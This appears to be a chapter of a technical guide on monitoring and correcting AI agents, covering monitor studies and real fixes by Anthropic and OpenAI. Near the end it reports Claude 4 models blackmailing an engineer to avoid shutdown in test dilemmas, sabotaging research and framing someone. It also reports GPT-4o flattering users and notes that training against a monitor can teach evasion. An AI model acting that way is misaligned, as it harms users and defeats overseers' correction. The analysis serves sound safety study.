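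The researchers then let the predictor interrupt agents whenever it estimated a chance of failure above 60%, up to three times per run. They tested two kinds of interruption, each with the predictor's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for four versions in total. With a rollback, they undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. With a warning, they let the action go ahead but told the agent that the action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider.

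Three agents attempted 100 HotPotQA questions (which require facts from several articles), 30 GAIA tasks (which involve web browsing and other tools), and 202 ALFWorld tasks (simulated household chores).

| Tasks | Agent | Success when untouched | Success with interruptions, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
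| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

Even the best version lowered MiniMax-M2.1's HotPotQA score by about 26 points. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld with uncalibrated warnings. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 for this gain, which is the chance of a gain at least that large if the warnings did nothing. If that figure is uncorrected, their correction for testing four versions would raise it to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They treat the gain only as evidence of the effect's direction.

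Such an accurate predictor can do so much harm because AUROC measures how well it ranks steps, not how many healthy runs will cross a given threshold. In one test of Qwen on HotPotQA, 78 of the 100 runs received at least three interruptions, although 58 of the tasks would have succeeded without interruption. Recalibration cut interruptions by 71% for GLM, which lost little on HotPotQA, but by only 3% for MiniMax.

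In every HotPotQA run that an interruption spoiled, the agent had found the right answer within its first two steps when it ran without interruptions. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but the predictor interrupted it and it began a search. The search triggered more interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

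### Changing the timing and the message

Vasudev and colleagues tried to fix the method by varying the threshold from 40% to 90% with Qwen on HotPotQA, where the agent succeeded 57% of the time without intervention. The best threshold, 70%, gave a success rate of 54%. The results rose and fell without a clear pattern, and the 60% threshold gave 51% here but 54.7% in the main experiment, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

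Interrupting at random moments, as often as the predictor did, gave 49%, so the predictor's choice of moments added about two points at most. Allowing interruptions only after the fifth step gave 53%, which fits the finding that early interruptions caused the harm. But on ALFWorld the same delay removed Qwen's gain, so delaying interruptions isn't a safe general rule.

More detailed messages had mixed effects. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of what might be wrong, the success rate with warnings rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen but fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax.

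The researchers also calculated the effect of a perfect predictor, which would roll back only the runs that fail when left alone. It would raise success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent. They take this small maximum gain as a sign that prediction isn't the main problem. But for MiniMax, perfect prediction would turn a 26-point loss into a 4-point gain, so knowing which runs to leave alone would matter a great deal. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would gain 7 to 11 points, but an operator would need a reliable way to pick it.

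### The condition for a benefit

Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention. The recovery rate r is the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate d is the share of succeeding runs that it spoils. The intervention adds pr to the success rate and takes away (1 − p)d, so

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive when pr + pd > d, or

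p > d/(r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate how often interruptions rescue failing runs and how often they spoil successful ones. In their pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, these rates were 12% and 56% for Qwen. At those rates, interrupting helps only if the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time. Qwen failed 89% of the time, so interrupting it should help. The predicted gain was 4.7 points, which is what rollback achieved in the pilot.

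That agreement doesn't test the formula, because all three rates came from the same runs. In any one set of runs, p exceeds the threshold exactly when the intervention rescues more runs than it spoils. The formula predicts something only when an operator applies r and d to new tasks, and those rates may not carry over. Qwen failed 94% of the time on the full ALFWorld set. With the pilot's rates, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points there, but the two versions of rollback gained 1 and 2 points.

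The pilot's disruption rate was also very uncertain. The percentages are consistent with three runs of each task, which would mean that 16 of the 150 runs without intervention succeeded and that rollback turned nine of those successes into failures. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and three quarters.

An agent that rarely fails is much harder to help. The refund agent breaks a rule in 4% of its runs, so the monitor helps only if d is less than a twenty-fourth of r. A monitor that rescued 60% of the bad runs would have to spoil fewer than 2.5% of the good ones. The formula gives rescued and spoiled runs equal weight, though. If a wrongful payment costs the shop ten times as much as a needless refusal, the monitor could spoil up to 25% of the good runs before it did more harm than good.

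### Fixed rules and a stronger adviser

LivePlan, a monitor for programming agents, did much better. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, built it to detect ten patterns of drift within a run using fixed rules. The patterns include repeating an action in a loop, searching too long for a bug, and submitting a fix without testing it. LivePlan blocks the most serious actions and lets the others proceed, and in both cases it advises the agent on its next step. The advice comes from a stronger AI model, which LivePlan consults at most once every five steps, using ready-made messages in between.

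The researchers chose the limits for "too long" from runs that the monitor had not interrupted. The longest stretch in one phase of work averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed runs, so they set the limit at seven.

LivePlan raised the success rates of three agents on both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, two collections of real software problems. The gains in the six comparisons ranged from 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points and averaged 9.9, for an extra $0.08 per task. Even MiniMax-M2.5, which failed only 26% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, gained 5 points there. LivePlan rescued 28 of its runs and spoiled seven, which puts the failure rate above which interrupting helps on balance at about 8%, compared with 82% in the ALFWorld pilot.

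Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with three other methods on SWE-bench Pro. The first consulted the same adviser every five steps. The second kept LivePlan's rules but used only the ready-made messages. The third was full replanning, in which the adviser read the record of a completed run and wrote a new plan, and the agent started again. The totals below cover all three agents but exclude runs in which a method never intervened.

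| Method | Runs rescued | Runs spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |
| Advice every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| Same rules, ready-made messages | 68 | 44 |
| Full replanning | 63 | 60 |

LivePlan did better than periodic advice because it spoiled fewer runs. The researchers argue that a model asked to give corrections tends to find something to correct. In one run, the agent had just opened the code containing the bug when the scheduled adviser wrongly told it to keep looking. Two of the agents received more than seven pieces of advice per run on the five-step schedule, but three or fewer from LivePlan. Full replanning gave more detailed instructions, so its mistakes had larger effects. One new plan sent an agent looking for a file that didn't exist.

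Fixed rules can't be the whole explanation, because the version with ready-made messages also used fixed rules and still spoiled 44 runs. The agent needed useful advice as well. A lack of it may partly explain why Vasudev and colleagues' warnings did so badly, since the standard message said only that the action might lead to failure. LivePlan's adviser could often identify the fault, but it was a stronger model than the agent, so a business whose agent already runs on the best model available might gain less.

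An outside test found that LivePlan helps overall, but did not show that it works better than periodic advice. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested LivePlan with Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses on 300 software problems, and success rose by 9.7 and 11.3 points. Advice every five steps raised success by 17.0 points in one harness and 6.7 in the other. LivePlan did worse than periodic advice in the harness where the agent wrote free-form commands, which may be hard to classify with fixed rules. Rules can also miss mistakes in reasoning. In a separate test, 35 of the 152 runs that failed under LivePlan had never triggered a rule.

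Cadence, the researchers' own monitor, uses a model to judge the agent's progress. It checks less often when the agent is doing well, and it can replace a bad step or offer advice. It produced gains of 25.3 and 15.7 points, but only 4.7 with GPT-5-mini, which succeeded nearly half the time without intervention.

### How many runs would have changed anyway?

All these counts compare two runs of the same task, and an agent can succeed once and fail the next time without any intervention. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, and someone runs it twice without intervening. The second run will fail on 40% of the tasks that the first got right and succeed on 60% of the tasks that the first got wrong, so d appears to be 40% and r appears to be 60%. The net change is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4, or zero.

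The net result is correct, but the rates are misleading as a basis for forecasts. On harder tasks with a 70% failure rate, using them would predict a gain of 30 percentage points from an intervention that does nothing. Real outcomes usually repeat more often than in this example, because some tasks are easy for an agent and others are too hard. Only comparing repeated runs without the intervention can show how often outcomes change by chance.

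Vasudev and colleagues matched tasks and starting conditions but didn't report such a comparison, though their figures for the better of two runs allow a rough one. If taking the better of two untouched runs adds 11 percentage points to the success rate, the second run must have succeeded where the first failed on 11% of all tasks, and on average the reverse would happen equally often. The table applies this calculation to HotPotQA and compares the result with recalibrated rollback.

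| Agent | Failing runs rescued by rollback | Failing runs rescued by a plain rerun | Successes spoiled by rollback | Successes spoiled by a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 23% | 9% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11% | 31% | 46% | 17% |

These estimates come from the paper's success rates because its totals for rescued and spoiled runs are inconsistent with them. The totals for MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA are 61 rescued and 62 spoiled, which would mean almost no net loss.

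For Qwen and GLM, rollback spoiled about as many successes as a plain rerun would have, so chance could account for nearly all of the apparent disruption. Rollback fell short because it rescued fewer failures than a rerun. MiniMax's disruption rate was far above chance, so the interruptions did harm it. The ALFWorld pilot has no equivalent figures. An agent that succeeds only 11% of the time may owe many of its successes to luck, and a plain rerun might also have spoiled a large share of them.

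Liu and colleagues ran the untouched agents twice on SWE-bench Pro, and 80% to 88% of tasks had the same outcome both times, depending on the agent. On those tasks alone, LivePlan's gains for the three agents were 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, compared with 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 on the full set. About half of its extra successes were on tasks whose outcome could change by chance. LivePlan may still have caused those successes, since advice is probably most useful on tasks that an agent can only just manage. Its mean gain on SWE-bench Pro would be about 9 points instead of 11 if measured against the average of both untouched runs.

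Between the two runs without intervention, about 120 of some 790 outcomes changed. If they changed equally in both directions, simply rerunning the tasks would turn about 60 failures into successes and about 60 successes into failures, almost exactly as full replanning did. LivePlan turned only 11 successes into failures, so its advice probably also prevented some failures that would have happened by chance.

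Wang and colleagues compared each run monitored by Cadence with a single run without it. Two experts judged Cadence's intervention critical in 112 successful runs. In 22 of those cases, the agent had also solved the task without Cadence.

In the cleanest comparison, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Sentry*) took 200 moments when their monitor had detected a problem, such as an agent repeating itself, and continued each run in two copies, one with advice and one without. Within ten steps, 60.5% of the advised copies had recovered, but so had 33.5% of the unadvised ones. Without the unadvised copies for comparison, the advice would have seemed more than twice as effective as it was. The advised copy finished with a higher score in 74 pairs and a lower one in 25, and the rest were tied. Some of those 25 losses were probably due to chance, because two unadvised copies wouldn't always finish with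 the same score either.

Ji and colleagues also tested a monitor that gives advice at every scheduled check, whether or not it has found a problem. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent's average score was 0.136 with this monitor, 0.170 with no monitor and 0.468 with the full system. This suggests that deciding when to intervene can matter more than Vasudev and colleagues' experiments imply.

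Keeping advice permanently in view can also hurt performance. Sentry keeps a list of lessons from past recoveries and normally shows the agent only those that match its current problem. When the researchers also showed the whole list throughout each run, the score on new WebShop tasks fell from 0.364 to 0.296. For the refund agent, a reminder that appears only when it tries to pay before checking identity might therefore work better than another permanent line in the prompt.

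### Drift alerts and second thoughts

An alert can also arrive before the agent has done anything. Nautilus Compass (Wang, 2026), a tool for coding agents, compares each user request with example sentences describing good and bad behaviour. If the request resembles the bad examples, the tool adds an alert to the agent's context. Wang tested these alerts on six models with 20 risky requests, and another model scored the replies from 0 to 1.

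The average score rose by 0.010, well within chance. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved by 0.071, which was statistically significant by itself but not after correcting for the four kinds of behaviour tested. Scores for refusing destructive actions fell by 0.027, which could also be chance. Wang suggests that the alert may have drawn attention to such actions by quoting them, for example a command to delete a directory. The test covered only single replies, so it can't show what the alerts would do over a whole run.

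Asking a model to reconsider its own answer involves the same trade-off, since revision can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. The comparison is cleaner here because an unrevised answer stays the same. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied revision in 29 open models that received no new information. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no reading questions, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems.

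A model that is usually right can lose accuracy when asked to revise its answers. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But only 10.7% of its initial answers were wrong, less than the 13.5% needed for corrections to offset new errors, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B got only 17% of its initial answers right on GSM8K, so it gained 25.5 points even though it spoiled 19% of those correct answers. The wording of the request also mattered, since on BoolQ, instructions that pushed harder for a change of answer added more errors than corrections.

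Newer models are better at revising their answers, especially when they can check their work. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, reasoning questions and word games in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, and revision usually helped. In the logic puzzles, where a model can test a proposed solution against every condition, every model improved, and revision turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. But on one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% had been right at first, so revision made more than a third of its correct answers wrong.

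The refund agent faces both kinds of question. It can look up whether the customer passed an identity check, so asking it to recheck is probably safe. The agent can less easily check whether a customer's reason for a late return deserves an exception, so asking it to reconsider may only replace one guess with another.

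## What have fixes applied to every user done to deployed models?

When a developer changes a default setting, a shared prompt or the model itself, the change can reach every run, including those that never had the problem, whereas a monitor that interrupts a run can spoil only that run. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described such changes that went wrong, all concerning drift across days and versions. ChatGPT is mostly a chatbot and not an agent, but OpenAI corrects it with prompt edits, retraining and rollbacks, which developers also use on agents. The companies wrote most of these accounts because people had noticed something wrong, so the cases can show how corrections fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

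### Claude Code: less reasoning and fewer words

Three changes led to the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic intended two as corrections, one for long waits and one for wordiness. The third was a bug in a measure to save time and money.

| Change | Reason | In force, 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Some waits were so long that the program seemed frozen | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
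| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | Make old sessions quicker and cheaper to resume | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | Opus 4.7 wrote too much | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results than high effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and it avoided the very long waits. The company therefore knew that results would be slightly worse and judged the shorter waits worth it. Occasional long waits were a normal part of high effort, so changing the setting was a redesign of the kind Deming recommended rather than over-adjustment. But it reduced reasoning for everyone who kept the default, even though only some users had the long waits it was meant to prevent. Limiting only the longest stretches of reasoning would have been a narrower fix,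 although the hardest tasks may need that much reasoning.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic had foreseen this side effect but underestimated how much users would mind, and it responded late. At first it kept medium as the default and made the setting easier to find, with start-up notices and an on-screen selector, but most users stayed on medium. After 34 days, Anthropic changed the default back to high. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, now starts at an even higher setting.

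The delay was partly excusable. Anthropic's engineers began investigating in early March, but the complaints at first resembled normal variation, and neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. Each of the three changes affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The caching bug was still deleting reasoning from resumed sessions on 8 April, a day after Anthropic restored the default, so anyone watching total complaints that week could have concluded that restoring the default hadn't worked.

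Anthropic wanted Claude Code to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The change was unrelated to correcting behaviour, and it passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. An operator who saw only the symptoms, forgetfulness and repetition, might have added a prompt line telling the agent to remember its earlier work, but that could not have restored the deleted text.

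The length limit was a more ordinary correction, and its harm was a side effect. Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no drop in performance, and Anthropic released the new prompt with Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit four days after introducing it.

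It's hard to judge how reliable the 3% figure is because Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the evaluation contained. Detecting such a small drop reliably takes many tasks, which may be why weeks of testing missed it. The engineers also compared several lines on several evaluations, so a single drop could be a false alarm, as it could for an operator who watches 50 charts. Chance is less likely, though, because two models showed matching drops. Either way, Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to remove the limit, since the only downside would be some extra words.

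Anthropic wrote the limit for Opus 4.7, but two older models received it too. The company has since added guidance to its development instructions to apply such changes only to the model they target.

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also reduced the standard and light thinking times of GPT-5.2 on 10 January 2026 because users preferred faster replies. The same update accidentally reduced the extended setting, which exists for users who want longer reasoning. OpenAI restored that setting 25 days later.

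### ChatGPT's changing tone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, though not in response to drift. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to improve the default personality and make it feel more intuitive. Instead, ChatGPT began to flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains more fully that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal. A reward signal scores the model's replies during training, which makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,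 which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that are harmless on their own can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering reply, and two new signals each add 0.6 points to it. With one new signal, the reply still loses 0.4 points overall, but with both it gains 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage flattery. Testing each signal separately would not have revealed the problem.

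OpenAI tested the combined update, and most of its automated evaluations looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. That was weak reassurance, because user approval had helped push the model towards flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users.

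The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The failure was a side effect of combining changes, and OpenAI had ignored an early warning before the release.

Over the following year OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone. Users found GPT-5, released in August 2025, too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as promising small touches such as "Good question" and reporting no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. In November OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a model that was "warmer by default", and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The table adds the smaller changes from OpenAI's release notes.

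| Date | Change in tone |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o uses more emojis |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o becomes slightly more concise, with fewer emojis |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o flatters users, and OpenAI withdraws the update within days |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes warmer after complaints that it is too formal |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is warmer by default, and users complain of overfamiliarity |
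| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer caveats, then fewer teasing offers to say more |

### Overshoot, or users who disagree?

This looks like overshoot, with each correction going too far and the next one reversing it. (Rule 3 of the funnel experiment produces a similar alternation, but with growing swings, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT's grew.) The best evidence is a pair of updates to the same model, described as "more conversational" and, 19 days later, "more measured". The complaints that GPT-5 was too formal and GPT-5.1 overfamiliar are weaker evidence, because each followed the launch of a new model, whose tone depends on much more than the last correction. After April 2025 OpenAI promised to steer its training and prompts away from flattery, which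 could have made GPT-5 more formal, but this is a guess.

Users who want different things could produce the same alternation without any overshoot. Suppose users' preferred level of warmth follows a normal distribution, and people complain if ChatGPT's tone is more than 1.5 standard deviations from what they like. At the best single setting, 6.7% of users will find the tone too cold and 6.7% will find it too warm. If the developer responds to the complaints about coldness by making the tone half a standard deviation warmer, those complaints fall to 2.3% of users, and a developer who counted only them would think the change had worked. But complaints about too much warmth rise to 15.9%, which raises the total from 13% to 18%, and most of the users complaining now want the opposite correction.

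The reaction to the August update supports this explanation. Some users objected in reply to OpenAI's announcement, when the rollout was only starting. Many had probably not tried the new version, so they were objecting to the direction of the change, not its size. One asked OpenAI not to make the "silent majority" suffer for the sake of a "vocal minority".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have agreed that no single tone would suit everyone. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases* (2025) quotes a post in which he called letting users customise ChatGPT's style the real solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* also reports that he promised adjustable styles. OpenAI had made the same point after the April rollback, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. With GPT-5.1, it added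 three preset personalities (Professional, Candid and Quirky) to the existing ones and began testing separate controls for warmth, length and emojis.

In the example above, customisation could help a great deal. If the developer offered two settings, one 0.8 standard deviations above the average preference and one 0.8 below, and all users picked the one that suited them better, only 2.1% would complain. But most Claude Code users kept the default effort setting even after Anthropic drew attention to it. If only one ChatGPT user in five made a choice, and unhappy users were no more likely to do so than others, 11% would still complain. Unhappy users have more reason to look for the setting, so the real gain would probably be larger.

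Customisation has other limits. OpenAI observes that preferences vary between conversations as well as between people, so someone who wants brisk answers about a spreadsheet may want a gentler reply after a bad day. Some users may also like a tone that harms them. The people who tried the April update before its release liked it. OpenAI can't safely let users decide whether ChatGPT encourages them to act on their anger, as it can with the number of emojis they see.

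After April 2025, the most likely problem was a different kind of side effect, where pleasing one group of users annoyed another. OpenAI may also have reacted to noise, since the people who complain online aren't a random sample of users, and OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts how many people complained. If the users who found GPT-5 too formal were the same ones who found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar, overshoot would be the better explanation.

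### The goblins

ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for this personality led its models to fill their metaphors with goblins, including in replies to people who had never chosen it.

OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, when it checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after complaints that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither rise looked especially alarming at the time.

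Chance is unlikely to explain a rise that large in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI doesn't give the word's original frequency, but suppose it appeared once in every 10,000 replies. In a million replies, it would have gone from about 100 appearances to about 275. Control limits that allowed only for random variation in the count would have been 70 and 130. Even if day-to-day variation made the limits several times wider, the new count would probably have fallen outside them. OpenAI's decision not to investigate the rise in "goblin" makes more sense as a judgment that the metaphors were harmless and investigators had other work to do.

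In March 2026, GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and OpenAI investigated again, this time splitting ChatGPT's traffic by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per reply with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI would have expected a more even spread if the habit had come from an internet trend. The overall average had hidden this concentration in a small part of the traffic.

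The personality's prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that didn't. It found that it had been rewarding the habit without knowing it. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies that contained those words.

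The remaining third of the goblin mentions came from replies without the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt, even though OpenAI applied the reward only with it. According to OpenAI, the reward made the model use the word more often, and some of its replies then became examples for further training, which strengthened the habit and spread it beyond one personality. When OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

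OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But the company had already started training GPT-5.5, which used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. When staff noticed mentions of goblins in Codex, OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress them.

The instruction was a sensible stopgap, because a prompt edit takes effect faster than retraining. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove it. But an instruction like this hides a habit without changing the training behind it, so counting how often the model mentions goblins no longer shows whether the habit remains. To find out whether the filtered data had worked, OpenAI would need to test a later model without the instruction.

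Here a side effect of training caused the habit, and a late response let it spread to another model. Splitting the traffic in November would have taken little effort and might have revealed the Nerdy connection about four months earlier. OpenAI doesn't say when GPT-5.5's training began, so it's unclear whether that would have been in time for that model. The delay did little damage, but it would have mattered more if the reward had encouraged something like skipping identity checks.

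### How a fix for one behaviour changes others

A model reads all its instructions together, so the effect of a new one depends on those already there. The length limit in Claude Code caused damage "in combination with other prompt changes", according to Anthropic. Suppose the refund agent's prompt tells it to explain the policy behind every refusal, and the operator adds a limit of 60 words per reply. The agent can follow both instructions, but it may stay under the limit by leaving out how the customer can appeal, which neither instruction would cause alone.

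Each new instruction can interact with every existing one, so the operator who added 14 instructions in 90 days would have 91 possible pairs, besides their interactions with the original prompt. Removing one line at a time, as Anthropic did, shows what each line does when all the others are present. If two lines are harmful only in combination, removing either one makes the problem disappear, so both seem to be the cause. Adding each line separately to a bare prompt would not reveal the problem.

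Instructions can also affect behaviour their author hadn't considered. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so a limit on words probably removed some useful work too. In June 2025 OpenAI released a new version of its o4-mini model to improve the length of replies, then withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase, and the content may not have got worse if longer replies simply gave the monitor more text to flag. Measuring reply length would have missed the problem with either model.

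The effects of retraining can spread further than those of a prompt edit because retraining changes the model itself, so a reward meant for one personality can alter all of them. OpenAI found the reward that caused the problem by comparing scores for replies to the same task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

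The effects of training can also spread in useful ways. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) added tool descriptions to Anthropic's safety training without changing the users' requests. The task never required the tools, but the model still improved faster on tests in which it acted as an agent with tools. Fictional stories about AIs that behave well also helped, although the stories weren't written to resemble the tests.

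### Better scores on the test, but not elsewhere

A correction can also carry over too little to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train the model on tens of thousands of similar dilemmas in which it behaved well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the tests after different kinds of training.

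| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

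Training on examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect unless the examples also gave reasons. But a broader automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues found no reduction in misbehaviour in models trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test. The training had improved the test results but little else. They consider this risky because the test no longer reveals a problem that still exists. More generally, training a model against any monitor can weaken the monitor, since the model may learn to avoid detection without giving up the behaviour.

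Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released. After Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The advice data worked better. In these examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they look very different from the tests. Training on them matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on overall misbehaviour in the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's document setting out Claude's values. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

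Kutasov and colleagues chose this remedy after looking for the cause. They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, as OpenAI's had with the goblins. But misbehaviour kept falling as training continued, which counted against that idea. They concluded that the safety training hadn't taught the model how to behave as an agent with tools, because nearly all of it was ordinary chat. If a bad reward had been the cause, removing it would have been the better remedy, and more examples of good behaviour might have done little.

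They still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as one particular trick that gets past a model's safeguards. An operator can also distinguish narrow faults from broader ones. If the refund agent misreads one supplier's date format, a few examples of that format may be enough. If it skips identity checks whenever a customer sounds upset, examples with upset customers may fix those cases but leave it just as willing to skip the check for someone who claims to be in a hurry.

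Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success with targeted fixes in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher that worked on one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery. It proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again. It aimed to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods reduced all ten faults in the study. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the automated researcher hadn't trained for, to simulated multi-turn conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the automated researcher closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

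So a targeted fix can generalise without damaging other abilities, at least when developers can measure both. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already covered. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025, and probably nobody had a benchmark for goblins. The researchers also fixed each fault separately, whereas the April update combined changes that had each looked good alone.

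Finding the cause of a fault may become harder as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, now puts more effort into tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its context influenced the decision. A model's written reasoning can help answer these questions, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Operators who read transcripts of failed runs may therefore learn less and less about why the runs failed.

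OpenAI traced the source of the goblin mentions without relying on the model's written reasoning, because it could split its traffic by personality and see how its reward signals scored each reply. A company that rents its model can also split its own traffic, but it can't see the reward scores.

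## How can an operator find out whether a correction worked?

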